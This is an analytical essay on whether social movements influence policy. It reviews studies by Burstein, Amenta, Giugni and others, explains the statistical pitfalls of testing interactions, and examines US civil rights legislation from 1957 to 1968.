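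Some measures may also reflect either opinion or organisation. Burstein discusses O'Connor and Berkman's study of abortion policy in the American states. Opinion was strongly related to policy until they added each state's membership of the National Abortion and Reproductive Rights Action League (NARAL), which campaigned for legal abortion. Membership then predicted policy much better than opinion did, and the effect of opinion was no longer statistically significant. O'Connor and Berkman interpreted membership as a sign of how intensely people felt, which would make this a result about opinion, but it could equally be evidence that NARAL itself had influence. Burstein points out that distinguishing the two would require a separate measure of intensity.

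### Pooling the studies

In 2002 Burstein and April Linton reviewed studies from sociology and political science of how parties, interest groups and movement organisations affect policy. According to *Institutionalized Pluralism*, they found that interest organisations had a substantial impact in most studies, especially when they represented widely held views. This finding is consistent with both views. Burstein would expect organisations to have the most influence when they agree with the public, and in the mediation model a movement's influence depends on its setting.

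*The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2010) pooled articles published in eleven journals between 1990 and 2007 to test the sceptics' claim that organisations have no direct effect on policy once researchers take public opinion into account. In general, organisations still had a direct effect, although the result varied with how researchers had measured their resources and activity.

This is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, because controlling for opinion removes both false credit and any influence a movement has by changing opinion. But the controls may have been weak. Some researchers measure opinion by a district's demographic make-up or general political leanings, which reveal little about what voters think of a particular bill. A poor measure leaves some of the false credit in place. Reviews of this kind also usually count how many effects are statistically significant,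 which doesn't show how large they are.

Burstein's more recent tally, *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2019), collected every test of a theory of advocacy published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. The 19 theories were much alike, and most traced the influence of advocacy to politicians' concern about elections. Their predictions fitted the data just over half the time. Researchers rarely tested one theory against another, so the tally can't show whether a theory based on majorities predicts policy better than one based on movements.

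### Sixty proposals in Congress

All these reviews cover issues that somebody chose to study. Pollsters mostly ask about subjects in the news, and sociologists mostly write about well-known movements. Burstein argued in 2006 that estimates of the influence of opinion were too high, partly because of this selection. Burstein (2014) tried to avoid it in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, which he describes as the first study of a random sample of policy proposals. He took 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990, looked for polls on each one, and counted the actions for and against it that a set of publications had reported.

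He found that voters could get their way, but mainly on the few issues they noticed. On most other issues, organised groups did too little to matter much. He concluded that politics may be more a struggle for attention than a contest between the public and organised interests.

This weakens his own earlier argument as well as the case for movements. Most people have never heard of many of the proposals in Congress, so there may be no public opinion on them for legislators to obey. If there is usually no attentive majority, a theory in which legislators obey one can't explain most of what Congress does. But movement scholars can't assume that movements explain it instead, because most proposals have no movement behind them.

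The sample is weaker evidence of what a movement could do if it took up a neglected proposal. If hardly anyone campaigned for most of the 60 proposals, their outcomes show what happens without a campaign. Every proposal had also already reached Congress as a bill, so the study leaves out the agenda stage, where protest seems to matter most.

Burstein's earlier chapter gives reasons to expect organisations to have more influence when the public isn't paying attention, especially at the implementation stage. Judges and agency staff do not face voters, and the committees that oversee them often attract members whose constituents have a special stake in the issue. A vaguely worded new law leaves many decisions to these people, and their first decisions set precedents. An organisation that stays involved after the vote can shape those decisions until the results anger the public enough for the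 legislature to step in. But any organised group can do this, and a regulated industry usually has more staff to spare for it than a movement does.

### Majorities that do not get their way

If legislators reliably followed voters on prominent issues, policy would usually match majority opinion on them. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* compares the two on ten high-profile issues across the 50 states. State policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if policies were chosen at random. Studies of federal policy usually put the figure nearer two-thirds. Even when policy and opinion match, voters may not be the reason, because wealthy people or organised groups may have wanted the same thing. Researchers who leave those groups out make the same mistake that Burstein finds in research on movements.

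Historians of policy also give organised groups more credit than Burstein does. The political scientist Matt Grossmann compiled historians' explanations of 790 significant changes in domestic policy since 1945, mostly landmark laws. He reported in the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) that they cited interest groups more often than public opinion, events, the media or the courts. But this may be partly because lobbyists leave letters and meeting notes, while there are far fewer records of voters' mood. Grossmann's list also leaves out proposals that failed, and "interest groups" includes many organisations that are not movements.

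A majority can lose because a minority cares more about the issue. In the lead-pipe example, Senator Cole won her seat narrowly, and many of her voters belong to the tenants' union. Suppose most of her constituents mildly oppose the bill but will choose a candidate based on taxes and schools. She can support the bill without losing their votes, but could lose her seat if she disappoints the union. This is compatible with Burstein's hypothesis, which applies only when the issue matters to the majority. The hypothesis still leaves a direct role for a movement whose members vote on one issue, provided the landlords don't persuade everyone else to care about it too.

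### Members in every district

Theda Skocpol doubts the influence of advocacy groups that have a Washington office but few active members in the districts. Amenta and colleagues group her with Burstein among the scholars who think that movements other than labour have had little influence compared with other political forces. In a 2003 book she compared the 58 largest civic membership organisations in American history, about half of them movement organisations, and found that those with active local branches across the country had influence.

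The comparison covers only very large organisations, so it can't show what smaller ones achieve. It also doesn't establish that the branches produced the influence, because successful organisations may find it easier to open branches.

A dispute over mothers' pensions, which many American states introduced early in the twentieth century, shows how hard it is to separate the influence of women's groups from that of voters. Skocpol and her collaborators credited federations of women's groups with the pensions. Sparks and Walniuk replied that state legislators expected women to gain the vote soon and believed that women strongly favoured the pensions. Burstein agrees with Skocpol that her critics' data analysis was flawed, but objects that she never examined the effect of public opinion or explained why legislators would do what the federations asked. He also notes that in an article on the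 National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a law protecting unions, she and Kenneth Finegold gave more weight to the Democrats' election victories than to pressure from organised workers.

In the case of mothers' pensions, the two explanations may describe the same pressure. Women's clubs were among the best guides a state legislator had to how women in his district would vote. If he listened to the clubs for that reason, their federations had influence because their members would soon be voters.

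## Statistical tests of whether protest and allies work together

If legislators listened to women's clubs because the members would soon have votes, the clubs could have influenced legislators of any party. The mediation model also predicts that the same pressure achieves more where officials are already inclined to help. Researchers test this by looking for an interaction between a movement and its setting, and the result can depend on the scale they use to measure the effect.

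### Percentage points and odds

These invented figures give the chance that a bill passes.

| | No allies | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| No movement | 2% | 10% |
| Movement | 4% | 18.5% |

The movement raises a bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points without allies and by 8.5 with them. Over 200 bills, that is 4 extra laws without allies and 17 with them, which gives organisers a good reason to work where they have allies.

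Researchers who study yes-or-no outcomes often use a logit model, which works with odds, meaning the chance that a bill passes divided by the chance that it fails. Without allies, the movement raises the odds from 2/98 to 4/96, or from 0.0204 to 0.0417, which makes them 2.04 times as high. With allies, it raises them from 10/90 to 18.5/81.5, or from 0.111 to 0.227, which is also 2.04 times as high. With *M* for the movement and *A* for allies, each again scored 1 or 0, the model is:

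log odds of passage = *a* + *bM* + *cA* + *dMA*

The movement multiplies the odds by 2.04 and allies multiply them by 5.44. Since 0.0204 × 2.04 × 5.44 = 0.227, these two effects account for the whole table, so the interaction, *d*, is zero. A researcher who looked only at *d* would report that movements and allies do not work together, even though the movement gains more than four times as many laws where it has allies.

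A null interaction in a logit model is therefore compatible with the practical claim, but it counts against the stronger claim that a movement achieves nothing without allies. If the stronger claim were true, the chance without allies would be 2% with or without a movement, and *d* would be well above zero. The earlier invented figures for the lead-pipe campaign also show an interaction on the odds scale, because the campaign multiplied the odds by about 3 under an unsupportive government and by 6 under a supportive one.

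A movement adds the most percentage points to the chance of passage when the outcome is in doubt, so its gain doesn't keep growing as officials become friendlier. If allies alone brought the chance of passage to 90%, a movement that doubled the odds would raise it to about 95%. This may be why Townsend clubs seemed unnecessary in Utah and Washington, where friendly and capable officials were already likely to pay generous pensions.

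### How many bills a test needs

Interactions are hard to detect because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own margin of error. Suppose a researcher has 400 bills, 100 in each cell of the table. About 2 pass with neither protest nor allies, 4 with protest alone, 10 with allies alone and 18 or 19 with both. The estimate of what protest achieves without allies is then based on six laws.

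In this example the movement's effect on the odds is the same with and without allies, so the true ratio of the two effects is 1. With so few laws, the estimated ratio could easily fall anywhere from about 0.15 to 6.7. If allies really doubled the effect on the odds, the researcher would probably not detect the difference. Measuring the effects in percentage points would not help much. The gap between 8.5 and 2 points is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, and the researcher would need about 2,200 bills for an 80% chance of detecting it.

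Small studies also overestimate the interactions they detect. With 400 bills, an estimated ratio must exceed about 6.7 to be statistically significant. If the true ratio is 2, the result will be significant only when the estimate is more than three times too high. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see mostly these overestimates.

### Three movements over twenty years

Amenta and colleagues cited two articles as having tested for interactions and found no significant ones. One of them, Giugni's *Useless Protest?* (2007), in fact reported several significant interactions. Giugni followed the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995, counting the protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and the number of public statements political leaders made in favour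 of each cause. His policy measures included the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget, nuclear power's share of electricity and defence spending. For each pair of measures, he tested whether the level in one year predicted the change in policy in the next.

Ecology protests alone had almost no relationship with the agency's budget, with a standardised coefficient of 0.02. Supportive statements alone had a coefficient of 0.37, which was not significant. When Giugni multiplied protests by statements, the product had a significant coefficient of 0.48, which rose to 0.66 when he also multiplied by public opinion. Antinuclear protest combined with public opposition to new reactors was associated with lower growth in nuclear output, but only at the 10% significance level. Peace protests were associated with higher defence spending, the opposite of what the protesters wanted.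 Giugni concluded that movements have at best a moderate influence, and only in combination with allies or public opinion.

These results are much weaker evidence than they look, because Giugni's regressions included the product of protests and statements without also including each one separately. If there had been ten protests every year, the product would have been ten times the number of statements, and its coefficient would have been 0.37, the same as for statements alone, even with no joint effect. Some of the 0.48 may therefore come from statements.

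Giugni also used no control variables and had only 16 to 20 yearly observations for each joint test. Six of his 25 joint coefficients were significant at the 10% level, one of them in the wrong direction. Two or three would be expected by chance. He acknowledges most of these limits and argues that controls would probably have shrunk the effects further.

The results depended heavily on how protest and allies were measured. Multiplying ecology protests by the Democrats' share of seats gave a coefficient of only 0.04. Having more Democrats in Congress was also associated with more permits for nuclear reactors, so party was a poor measure of who the antinuclear movement's allies were. When Giugni replaced protests with campaign donations or membership figures, he found no joint effects on policy.

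A reviewer of Giugni's 2004 book on the same movements, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, pointed out that the same events can drive protest, opinion and policy, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### The same movements in Italy and Switzerland

Giugni's book also covered Italy and Switzerland. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed its data using QCA. They picked 30 periods of unusually high or low protest and recorded whether policy had changed in the movement's favour two years later, or five for nuclear power. Counting the periods in their data gives these results.

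| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |

Protest seems to have mattered for environmental policy but not for the other two. The peace movement's figures fit Meyer's finding that Americans protested against nuclear weapons most when the government was most belligerent. Defence budgets tend to fall once such periods end, so the figures probably do not mean that protest backfired.

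All three of the ecology movement's gains came in periods that Giugni and Yamasaki recorded as lacking allies in parliament. The only period of high protest that brought no gain, 1975–77 in the United States, was recorded as having allies. This apparently strong evidence against the mediation model depends on an odd measure of allies. Giugni and Yamasaki multiplied the allied party's share of seats by an index of how many parties the parliament had, then chose a cut-off. A Congress with 66% of its seats held by Democrats counted as having allies, but one with 59% did not. The measure also ignores who was president.

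They found only one country, Italy, where policy changed only when protest, favourable opinion and allies were all present. This result rests on two periods, and they appear to have miscoded one of them. Their cut-off for allies in Italy was a score of 121. The antinuclear movement of 1986 scored 94.5, yet they recorded it as having allies when they compared countries and as having none when they compared movements. If it had none, protest and favourable opinion were enough for policy to change in Italy.

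Their account of that period shows how quickly allies can appear. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nearly every Italian party supported nuclear power. Afterwards, all the major parties except the Christian Democrats turned against it, and the Christian Democrats followed shortly before the 1987 referendum that led to a moratorium. The movement went from having few allies when the protests began to having many when the decision came, so a single score for the period can't represent both.

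Two antinuclear movements, in Switzerland and the United States in 1977–79, had strong protest, favourable opinion and allies, yet Giugni and Yamasaki recorded no change in policy. These are counterexamples to the idea that the three together are enough. But the study measured policy by nuclear output, which responds slowly because reactors already under construction keep adding to it. The American industry nearly collapsed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which opponents of new reactors would have considered a change.

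### Thirty-five ratifications

Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak wrote the other article that Amenta and colleagues cited as finding no interactions. Their 2004 article analysed how American states voted on the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women and men equal rights under the constitution. The House approved the amendment by 354 to 24 in October 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 the following March, according to a University of Washington history of the campaign. It then needed 38 state legislatures to ratify it, but had only 35 by the deadline of 30 June 1982, according to a WGBH lesson on the defeat.

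Amenta and colleagues write that Soule and Olzak tested for interactions and found no significant ones, while Giugni lists Soule and Olzak among the scholars who argued that a movement's influence depends on its context. Both descriptions could be accurate if Soule and Olzak proposed such a dependence but their estimates did not clearly show it. However, Amenta and colleagues were wrong about Giugni's results, so their description of Soule and Olzak's article may also be unreliable.

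Even a clear null result would reveal little about whether protest and allies work together. Soule and Olzak used a hazard-rate model, which estimates how quickly states ratified, and in such a model, as in a logit, separate effects multiply. A movement that doubled the yearly rate of ratification everywhere would gain more states where that rate was already high, but the model would show no interaction. The test also included at most 35 ratifications. If these had been divided evenly among the four combinations of strong or weak movement and friendly or unfriendly legislature, the movement's proportional effect would still have had to be nearly four times as large in friendly states as in unfriendly ones to produce a significant interaction.

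Party is also an awkward measure of the amendment's allies. Both parties in Congress supported it overwhelmingly, so a Democratic legislature was not obviously friendlier to it than a Republican one, at least at the start. The campaign later faced organised opponents, above all STOP ERA, and leaving them out of a study could make the effect of their opposition look like a lack of allies.

Studying individual votes provides more data than comparing whole states. ICPSR's *A unique look at why the Equal Rights Amendment failed* describes a 2025 study in which J. M. Strickland matched 6,952 votes by state legislators with lobbyists' registrations for 374 legislative sessions. But legislators in the same chamber face the same campaigns and leaders, so their votes are far from independent. The study therefore has much less statistical power than it would with 6,952 independent votes.

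### Environmental laws in Congress

Several studies have tested whether environmental protest helped Congress pass laws. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes Jon Agnone's early results on 406 bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. Protest increased the chance of passage more than working inside the system did. Bills did much better when Democrats had a majority in Congress, but slightly worse under a Democratic president, which suggests that a friendly president is not necessarily a favourable context.

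In the final version, published in 2007 with data extended to 1998, Agnone found that each protest raised the likelihood of a pro-environmental law by 1.2%, according to Grist's *Where does our power originate*. The increase is proportional, so ten more protests would raise a 2% chance to about 2.25% and a 20% chance to about 22.5%. If Democratic majorities made laws more likely, each protest would therefore add more laws under them, even without an interaction between protest and Democratic control. Agnone's title, *Amplifying Public Opinion*, refers to a different joint effect, in which protest makes legislators respond more to what voters already want.

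Studies of much the same years have reached conflicting answers. In *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, Olzak and Soule (2009) linked protest to more hearings between 1961 and 1990. Those extra hearings did not come with more legislation, according to Ring-Ramirez and Earl in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*. Olzak and Soule also found that protest rose after earlier institutional activity, so some of the link between protest and hearings may reflect the effect of institutions on protest.

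Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy examined the same three decades in *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (2010). They found evidence that the movement directly influenced the passage of laws only when protest and institutional activity, such as work by national organisations, were both high. Both are the movement's own activities, so this result does not show that the movement needed allies in office.

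Researchers studying roughly the same movement and laws have variously found that protest helped, that it did not, and that it helped only alongside work inside institutions. Some of this disagreement must come from choices about which protests and laws to count and what to control for, so we should not put much weight on any one estimate. The studies agree more about hearings, which protest seems to increase.

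*Friends or Foes?* (Olzak, Soule and colleagues, 2016) tested which kind of ally helps, using more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996. Bills did better when their sponsors had environmental voting records near the middle of Congress than when the sponsors were more extreme. Congress also enacted bills faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, but protest by a sponsor's constituents made no difference. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Environmental legislation* (2014), found that bills sponsored by the movement's strong allies were significantly less likely to become law. Successful sponsors tended to belong to the dominant party.

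Strong allies may write more ambitious bills, which are harder to pass whoever sponsors them. They may also introduce some bills mainly to make a point. Even so, the finding affects how researchers should test the mediation model. In the lead-pipe example, Senator Boyd champions the bill, but a moderate from the majority party might be a better lead sponsor. A researcher who counted having a champion as a favourable context could find that allies reduce a movement's chances, even if a friendly governing party improves them.

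### A Bolivian pension with organised opponents

A Bolivian case suggests that a friendly government may still need substantial outside support. Anria and Niedzwiecki (2016), in *Social Movements and Social Policy*, studied the Renta Dignidad, a pension that, like Townsend's, did not require recipients to have paid contributions. The governing party, the Movement Towards Socialism (MAS), wanted the pension law, but opponents backed by economic elites mobilised heavily against it. Using newspaper reports, Anria and Niedzwiecki concluded that movements allied with the government were critical to passing the law because they counterbalanced this opposition.

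They argue that a highly mobilised opponent and a universal pension, from which every group could expect to benefit, were necessary but not sufficient for these varied movements to act together.

This supports a joint effect but does not fit the mediation model's expectation that limited protest is enough under a supportive government. In Bolivia, the government's supporters had to mobilise on a large scale because its opponents had. The strength of the opposition may therefore matter as much as the government's views. This is a single successful case without a statistical test, so it can't show how often friendly governments fail to pass such laws when movements don't mobilise.

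### Counting the studies

Amenta and colleagues make the claim most favourable to the mediation model, that 47 of 50 positive effects varied with other conditions. Their table does not quite support it. It divides all 54 examinations, including the four that found no positive effect, into 47 with varying effects and 7 without. The 47 include all five studies of movements for civil rights other than the black civil rights movement, but one of those five found no influence at all. So at most 46 of the 50 positive effects can have varied, which is still a large majority.

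A more important question is what the effects varied with.

| Condition | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Party in power | 18 |
| Different sorts of tactics | 11 |
| Stage of the legislative process | 6 |
| Something else | About 12 |

The last row gives the number left from the 47 when each examination is counted only once. Only the 18 in the first row, a third of all the examinations, directly address whether a movement does better under a friendly party. A study that finds protest more effective at the hearing stage, or alongside lobbying, shows that a movement's influence varies, but not that the movement needs allies. Some of the 18 may show only that allies increase a movement's influence, not that it has none without them.

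The success rate is suspiciously high. Of the 54 examinations, 49 looked for an interaction, and 47 of those reported one. Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data, so we would expect many more examinations to find none, even if joint effects were common. Amenta and colleagues probably counted generously. They included any case in which the size of a movement's effect varied with something else, as well as historical comparisons, which do not have to pass a significance test.

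Publication bias is another possible reason. If joint effects did not exist and each researcher tested one interaction at the usual 5% level, it would take about 940 studies to produce 47 false findings, and there can't be that many unpublished studies. But a researcher with several measures of protest and of political context could easily try ten interactions, and would then have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant by luck. In that case, about 117 studies would be enough. So bias is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, but it could have produced a good part of it.

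The review's concentration on a few large movements probably inflates the count too. Amenta (2009) and his co-authors identified more than 1,200 American movement organisations, in 34 families, that the New York Times covered during the twentieth century. The 2010 table names nine families and puts the remaining movements, American and foreign, in one category. All 11 examinations in that category found a positive influence that varied with something else. Scholars may be drawn to a little-known or foreign movement because it won something. They are least likely to study small movements that pressed unfriendly officials and won nothing, though those cases would best show what a movement can achieve without allies.

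## The civil rights laws of 1957–1968

The American civil rights movement was large and has been heavily studied, but its record includes the defeats and partial victories that research on movements often lacks. Between 1957 and 1968 Congress passed two weak civil rights laws and two strong ones, rejected a housing bill, and passed a housing law nineteen months later. The movement's cause and many of the legislators stayed the same, so comparing these six results is a good way to test the rival explanations.

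Democrats held both chambers of Congress throughout, but their southern members were the main opponents of civil rights and chaired many of the committees, so party control is a poor guide to which officials were friendly to the movement. Opponents in the Senate could also filibuster, prolonging debate so that a bill never came to a vote. From 1959, a cloture vote to end a filibuster needed two-thirds of the senators voting. Northern Democrats could not reach that number alone, so the pivotal officials were usually Republicans.

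### Two weak laws

President Eisenhower's administration first proposed a civil rights bill in 1956. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone 2003) cites scholars who attribute this to competition with the Soviet Union for the support of newly independent countries. The Senate removed the part of the bill that would have let the attorney general sue over segregation in schools and other public places. The 1957 Act let the attorney general sue officials who kept people from voting, but it allowed jury trials in many cases where officials defied the courts, and southern juries were nearly all white. The 1960 Act let federal judges appoint referees to register black voters, but only after a court had found a pattern of discrimination, so progress was slow.

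The 1957 Act came close to the kind of mainly symbolic gain, meant to reassure voters, that Amenta and colleagues mention. But it also created the Commission on Civil Rights and led to a Civil Rights Division in the Justice Department, whose officials became important in 1963. In the mediation model's terms, the weak law helped build a capable and sympathetic agency.

In 1959, before the sit-ins began in February 1960, the administration proposed the bill that became the 1960 Act. The sit-ins therefore cannot have put it on the agenda, but they could have strengthened it. By Andrews and Gaby's count of protests reported in the New York Times, February and March 1960 each had more black protest in the South than any month of 1963. But few senators had anything to fear from protests at lunch counters, and in the middle of that wave the Senate voted 53 to 42 against ending the southern filibuster.

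Sympathetic legislators were not new either. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) reports that the political scientists Brian Feinstein and Eric Schickler found Democrats becoming the party of civil rights as early as the 1940s. They compared state party platforms, and Schickler later credited the change in the North to black voters and industrial unions, which had both joined the Democratic coalition under Roosevelt. If he is right, the movement of the 1960s did not create its northern Democratic allies. But these allies had existed for more than fifteen years before Congress passed a strong law in 1964, so their presence alone does not explain the timing.

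### McAdam's explanation

Doug McAdam's explanation adds the movement's deliberate strategy to the migration and local organisation already in his model. Black voters in the North gave presidents a reason to act, but presidents also wanted the votes of white southerners. Their safest course was to do very little, and the movement had to change that.

The civil rights movement provoked its opponents in public. Protesters peacefully broke a segregation rule, local police or white crowds attacked them, and the violence became national news. The president then had to choose between intervening and appearing to tolerate the violence. Federal intervention encouraged the next campaign.

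Wasow describes how carefully organisers planned protests to attract news coverage. They often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma and Birmingham, Alabama, because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers, and Selma also because it was near television stations in Montgomery. A reporter in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, called even an unprecedented picket line "a dull story" when no violence followed. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, restrained his officers. When some protesters there threw bricks and bottles in July 1962, Martin Luther King called off demonstrations and declared a day of penance.

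By this account, the movement's influence depended on its opponents' conduct as well as on its allies. Similar marches could lead to a national crisis in Birmingham but little federal action in Albany, a difference that a researcher who counted only marches and friendly legislators could not explain.

Jenkins and colleagues tested a related part of McAdam's theory, the claim that political openings encourage protest. They counted African-American protests in each of the 50 years from 1948 to 1997. Converted from the logarithms they used, their estimates are:

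| Condition | Associated change in the number of protests |
|---|---|
| Divided party control of the federal government | About 2.3 times as many |
| One more point of northern Democratic strength in Congress, under a Democratic president | About 3% more |
| 10% more NAACP members | About 17% more |
| One more black member of Congress | About 11% fewer |

The winner's margin in the last presidential election had no significant effect on protest, although McAdam and others had emphasised close elections. Growth in black church membership did not increase protest either, but churches may still have mattered as places to organise.

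These estimates are less solid than the model's fit suggests, though it accounts for about 90% of the variation. One of the largest effects is that protest was more than eleven times as high during campaigns by Republican incumbents before 1968. Only 1956 and 1960 meet that condition, and those were also the years of the Montgomery bus boycott and the sit-ins. Divided government cannot explain why protest peaked in 1965, because Democrats then controlled the whole federal government. Most importantly, Jenkins and colleagues explain how often people protested, not why Congress passed laws.

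### From Birmingham to Kennedy's bill

The best evidence that protest changed national policy comes from the first half of 1963, because so little else had changed. The NAACP's leader, Roy Wilkins, thought 1962 was perhaps the movement's lowest point under President Kennedy. On 28 February 1963 Kennedy told Congress in moral terms that discrimination was wrong, but his proposals remained modest. In April, King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) began protests in Birmingham, Alabama, where police used dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, many of them schoolchildren. On 11 June, fifteen weeks after his February message, Kennedy made a sweeping proposal to the same Congress, asking it to guarantee everyone the right to service in hotels, restaurants, theatres and shops.

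Andrews and Gaby argue that Birmingham was not enough by itself. By one count, there were 758 demonstrations and more than 13,000 arrests in ten weeks that spring. The Justice Department had been sending officials to calm one city at a time, but it could not do that in dozens at once. It began tracking protest and desegregation in 389 southern cities. By the end of the year it had counted 2,062 demonstrations in 315 cities since mid-May, excluding the March on Washington.

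Officials first tried to persuade businesses to desegregate voluntarily. Over six weeks, Attorney General Robert Kennedy met governors, hotel and theatre owners, union leaders, clergy, lawyers and others. By the end of 1963, the Justice Department reported progress in 69% of southern cities. It presented the lack of progress in the other 31% as proof that the country needed a law.

Andrews and Gaby conclude that protest influenced officials because they saw it as widespread, lasting, disruptive and justified. That is plausible, but some of their evidence comes from documents written to persuade business owners. An official who wants a restaurant chain to desegregate has good reason to call further protest "inevitable", whether or not he believes it. The administration's actions are firmer evidence than these documents. It built a system for tracking protest, and Kennedy then proposed a bill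 that carried obvious political risks.

Andrews and Gaby also say that public opinion changed little in those months. That may be true of views on segregation, but according to Wasow, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Some of the rise may have followed Kennedy's speech, but it suggests that protest could have influenced him through voters as well as directly.

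### How the 1964 Act passed

The movement had less control over what Congress did with the bill. Kennedy's original version had no general ban on job discrimination by private employers, but a House committee added one that autumn. The March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom had taken place in August, so it could have influenced this change. But northern legislators had been introducing fair-employment bills since the 1940s, so the march wasn't the source of the idea.

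The employment ban, Title VII, was one of the Act's most important parts. The sociologist Wayne Santoro scored federal fair-employment laws on what they outlawed, whom they covered, what enforcement powers they gave, and whether they required employers to collect information or meet hiring targets. Andrews and Gaby report that, by this measure, Title VII was far more significant than anything adopted in the previous thirty years. A count of civil rights laws would not show this, because Congress did not pass more of them in 1964. In Santoro's "dramatic events–conventional politics" model of fair-employment policy, events such as protests matter most at first and ordinary political pressures matter more later. Title VII helped bring about this shift by giving workers a legal claim and creating a federal agency they could complain to.

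The House passed the bill by 290 to 130 in February 1964. In the Senate, southern Democrats filibustered until 10 June, when senators voted 71 to 29 for cloture, four more votes than they needed. The Senate had never before ended a filibuster against a civil rights bill. Forty-four Democrats and 27 Republicans voted for cloture. Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader, had negotiated changes that limited federal enforcement, and he persuaded many of his colleagues to vote for cloture. Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, signed the Act on 2 July.

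Many of these Republicans came from states with few black voters, so the movement could not easily threaten their seats. The threat of electoral defeat, the form of pressure the mediation model emphasizes, therefore explains little about the decisive vote. Other kinds of influence explain it better. Church groups lobbied midwestern senators, and the SCLC campaigned in St Augustine, Florida, that year partly to show the country why it needed the Act.

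Paul Burstein argued in his 1985 book on fair-employment law that public opinion deserves most of the credit, and that protest mattered mainly because it made voters care. His account fits the Senate vote well, because it explains why a Republican from a state with few black voters and few protests might support the bill. It fits Kennedy's decision less well, since he acted within weeks of the protests, while white attitudes had been changing for many years.

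The political scientist Taeku Lee argued in 2002 that activism had led public opinion. He used letters from citizens to presidents, which show what people cared about enough to write down, whether or not pollsters asked about it. He found that letter-writing and press coverage rose and fell with movement activity from year to year. But people who write to presidents are not typical of the public, and yearly figures are too coarse to show whether protest, coverage or letters came first.

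To examine the order of events, Wasow used daily data to test whether protests improved forecasts of the next day's headlines beyond what earlier headlines predicted. They did, and nonviolent protest also predicted speeches about civil rights in Congress and public concern about the issue. As a check, he tested pairs that should not be related, such as nonviolent protest and headlines about riots, and found no significant link in 17 of 18 tests. But speeches in Congress also predicted later coverage, so officials were influencing the agenda too. The results for public opinion are less reliable than those for headlines because the polls came at irregular intervals and Wasow had to estimate the values in between.

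Supporters of civil rights and segregationists alarmed by the protests could both have named civil rights as the most important problem, so the polls cannot show whether protest changed people's minds, as Lee believes, or only how much they cared about the issue.

### Selma and the Voting Rights Act

President Johnson's landslide in November 1964 brought more northern Democrats into Congress, and the Justice Department was working on voting proposals before the crisis in Selma. The SCLC began its campaign there in January 1965. On 7 March state troopers and sheriff's deputies beat marchers who were setting out for Montgomery, and television networks showed the film that night. Eight days later Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law and used the movement's words, "we shall overcome", in his speech.

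Johnson sent the voting rights bill to Congress on 17 March 1965. The Senate voted for cloture by 70 to 30 on 25 May and passed the bill by 77 to 19 the next day. The House passed its version by 333 to 85 in July, and Johnson signed the Act on 6 August. The process took about 20 weeks, compared with 54 for the 1964 Act. The new Act suspended literacy tests in places where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It also let the federal government send officials to register voters and required those places to get federal approval for new voting rules.

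Selma probably explains the speed of the voting rights bill and may explain some of its strength, because Johnson's advisers had been considering several options, including a constitutional amendment that would have taken years to ratify. It cannot explain why there was a bill, since voting rights were already on the agenda. A sympathetic president, a large friendly majority and a violent confrontation together produced a law that no earlier Congress had come close to passing, which is the joint effect the mediation model predicts. The law also increased the movement's later power, since the new voters could elect officials of their own.

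### The bill that failed in 1966

The same Congress, under the same president, then failed to pass the next civil rights bill. In 1966 Johnson proposed a ban on racial discrimination in selling and renting homes. That year the SCLC had joined local groups in a campaign against segregated housing in Chicago, and in July and August they marched through white neighbourhoods. White crowds attacked the marchers, and on 5 August a stone hit King. Four days later the House passed a version of the bill, with many exemptions, by 259 to 157. The Senate twice failed to end a filibuster, by votes of 54 to 42 and 52 to 41, about ten votes short each time, and the bill died on 19 September. Seventy senators had voted to end debate on the Voting Rights Act.

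In 1968 Congress passed a fair housing law. After three failed attempts, the Senate voted for cloture by 65 to 32 on 4 March, with no votes to spare, and passed the bill a week later. King was assassinated on 4 April. The House accepted the Senate's version by 250 to 172 on 10 April, and Johnson signed it the next day. The law eventually covered most housing, but the federal housing department could only investigate complaints and try to negotiate settlements. The Act also contained an anti-riot provision that conservatives had backed.

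The table rates all six bills on the mediation model's five conditions for major national change. As with pensions, the ratings are judgements made with the results already known.

| | 1957 | 1960 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable government | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Issue on the agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong organisation | In some cities | Growing | Yes | Yes | Yes, but dividing | Divided |
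| Credible claims | On voting | On voting | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Assertive action | Little | Against shops | Yes | Yes | In Chicago | Little, apart from riots |
| Result | Weak law | Weak law | Strong law | Strong law | Defeat | Broad law, weakly enforced |

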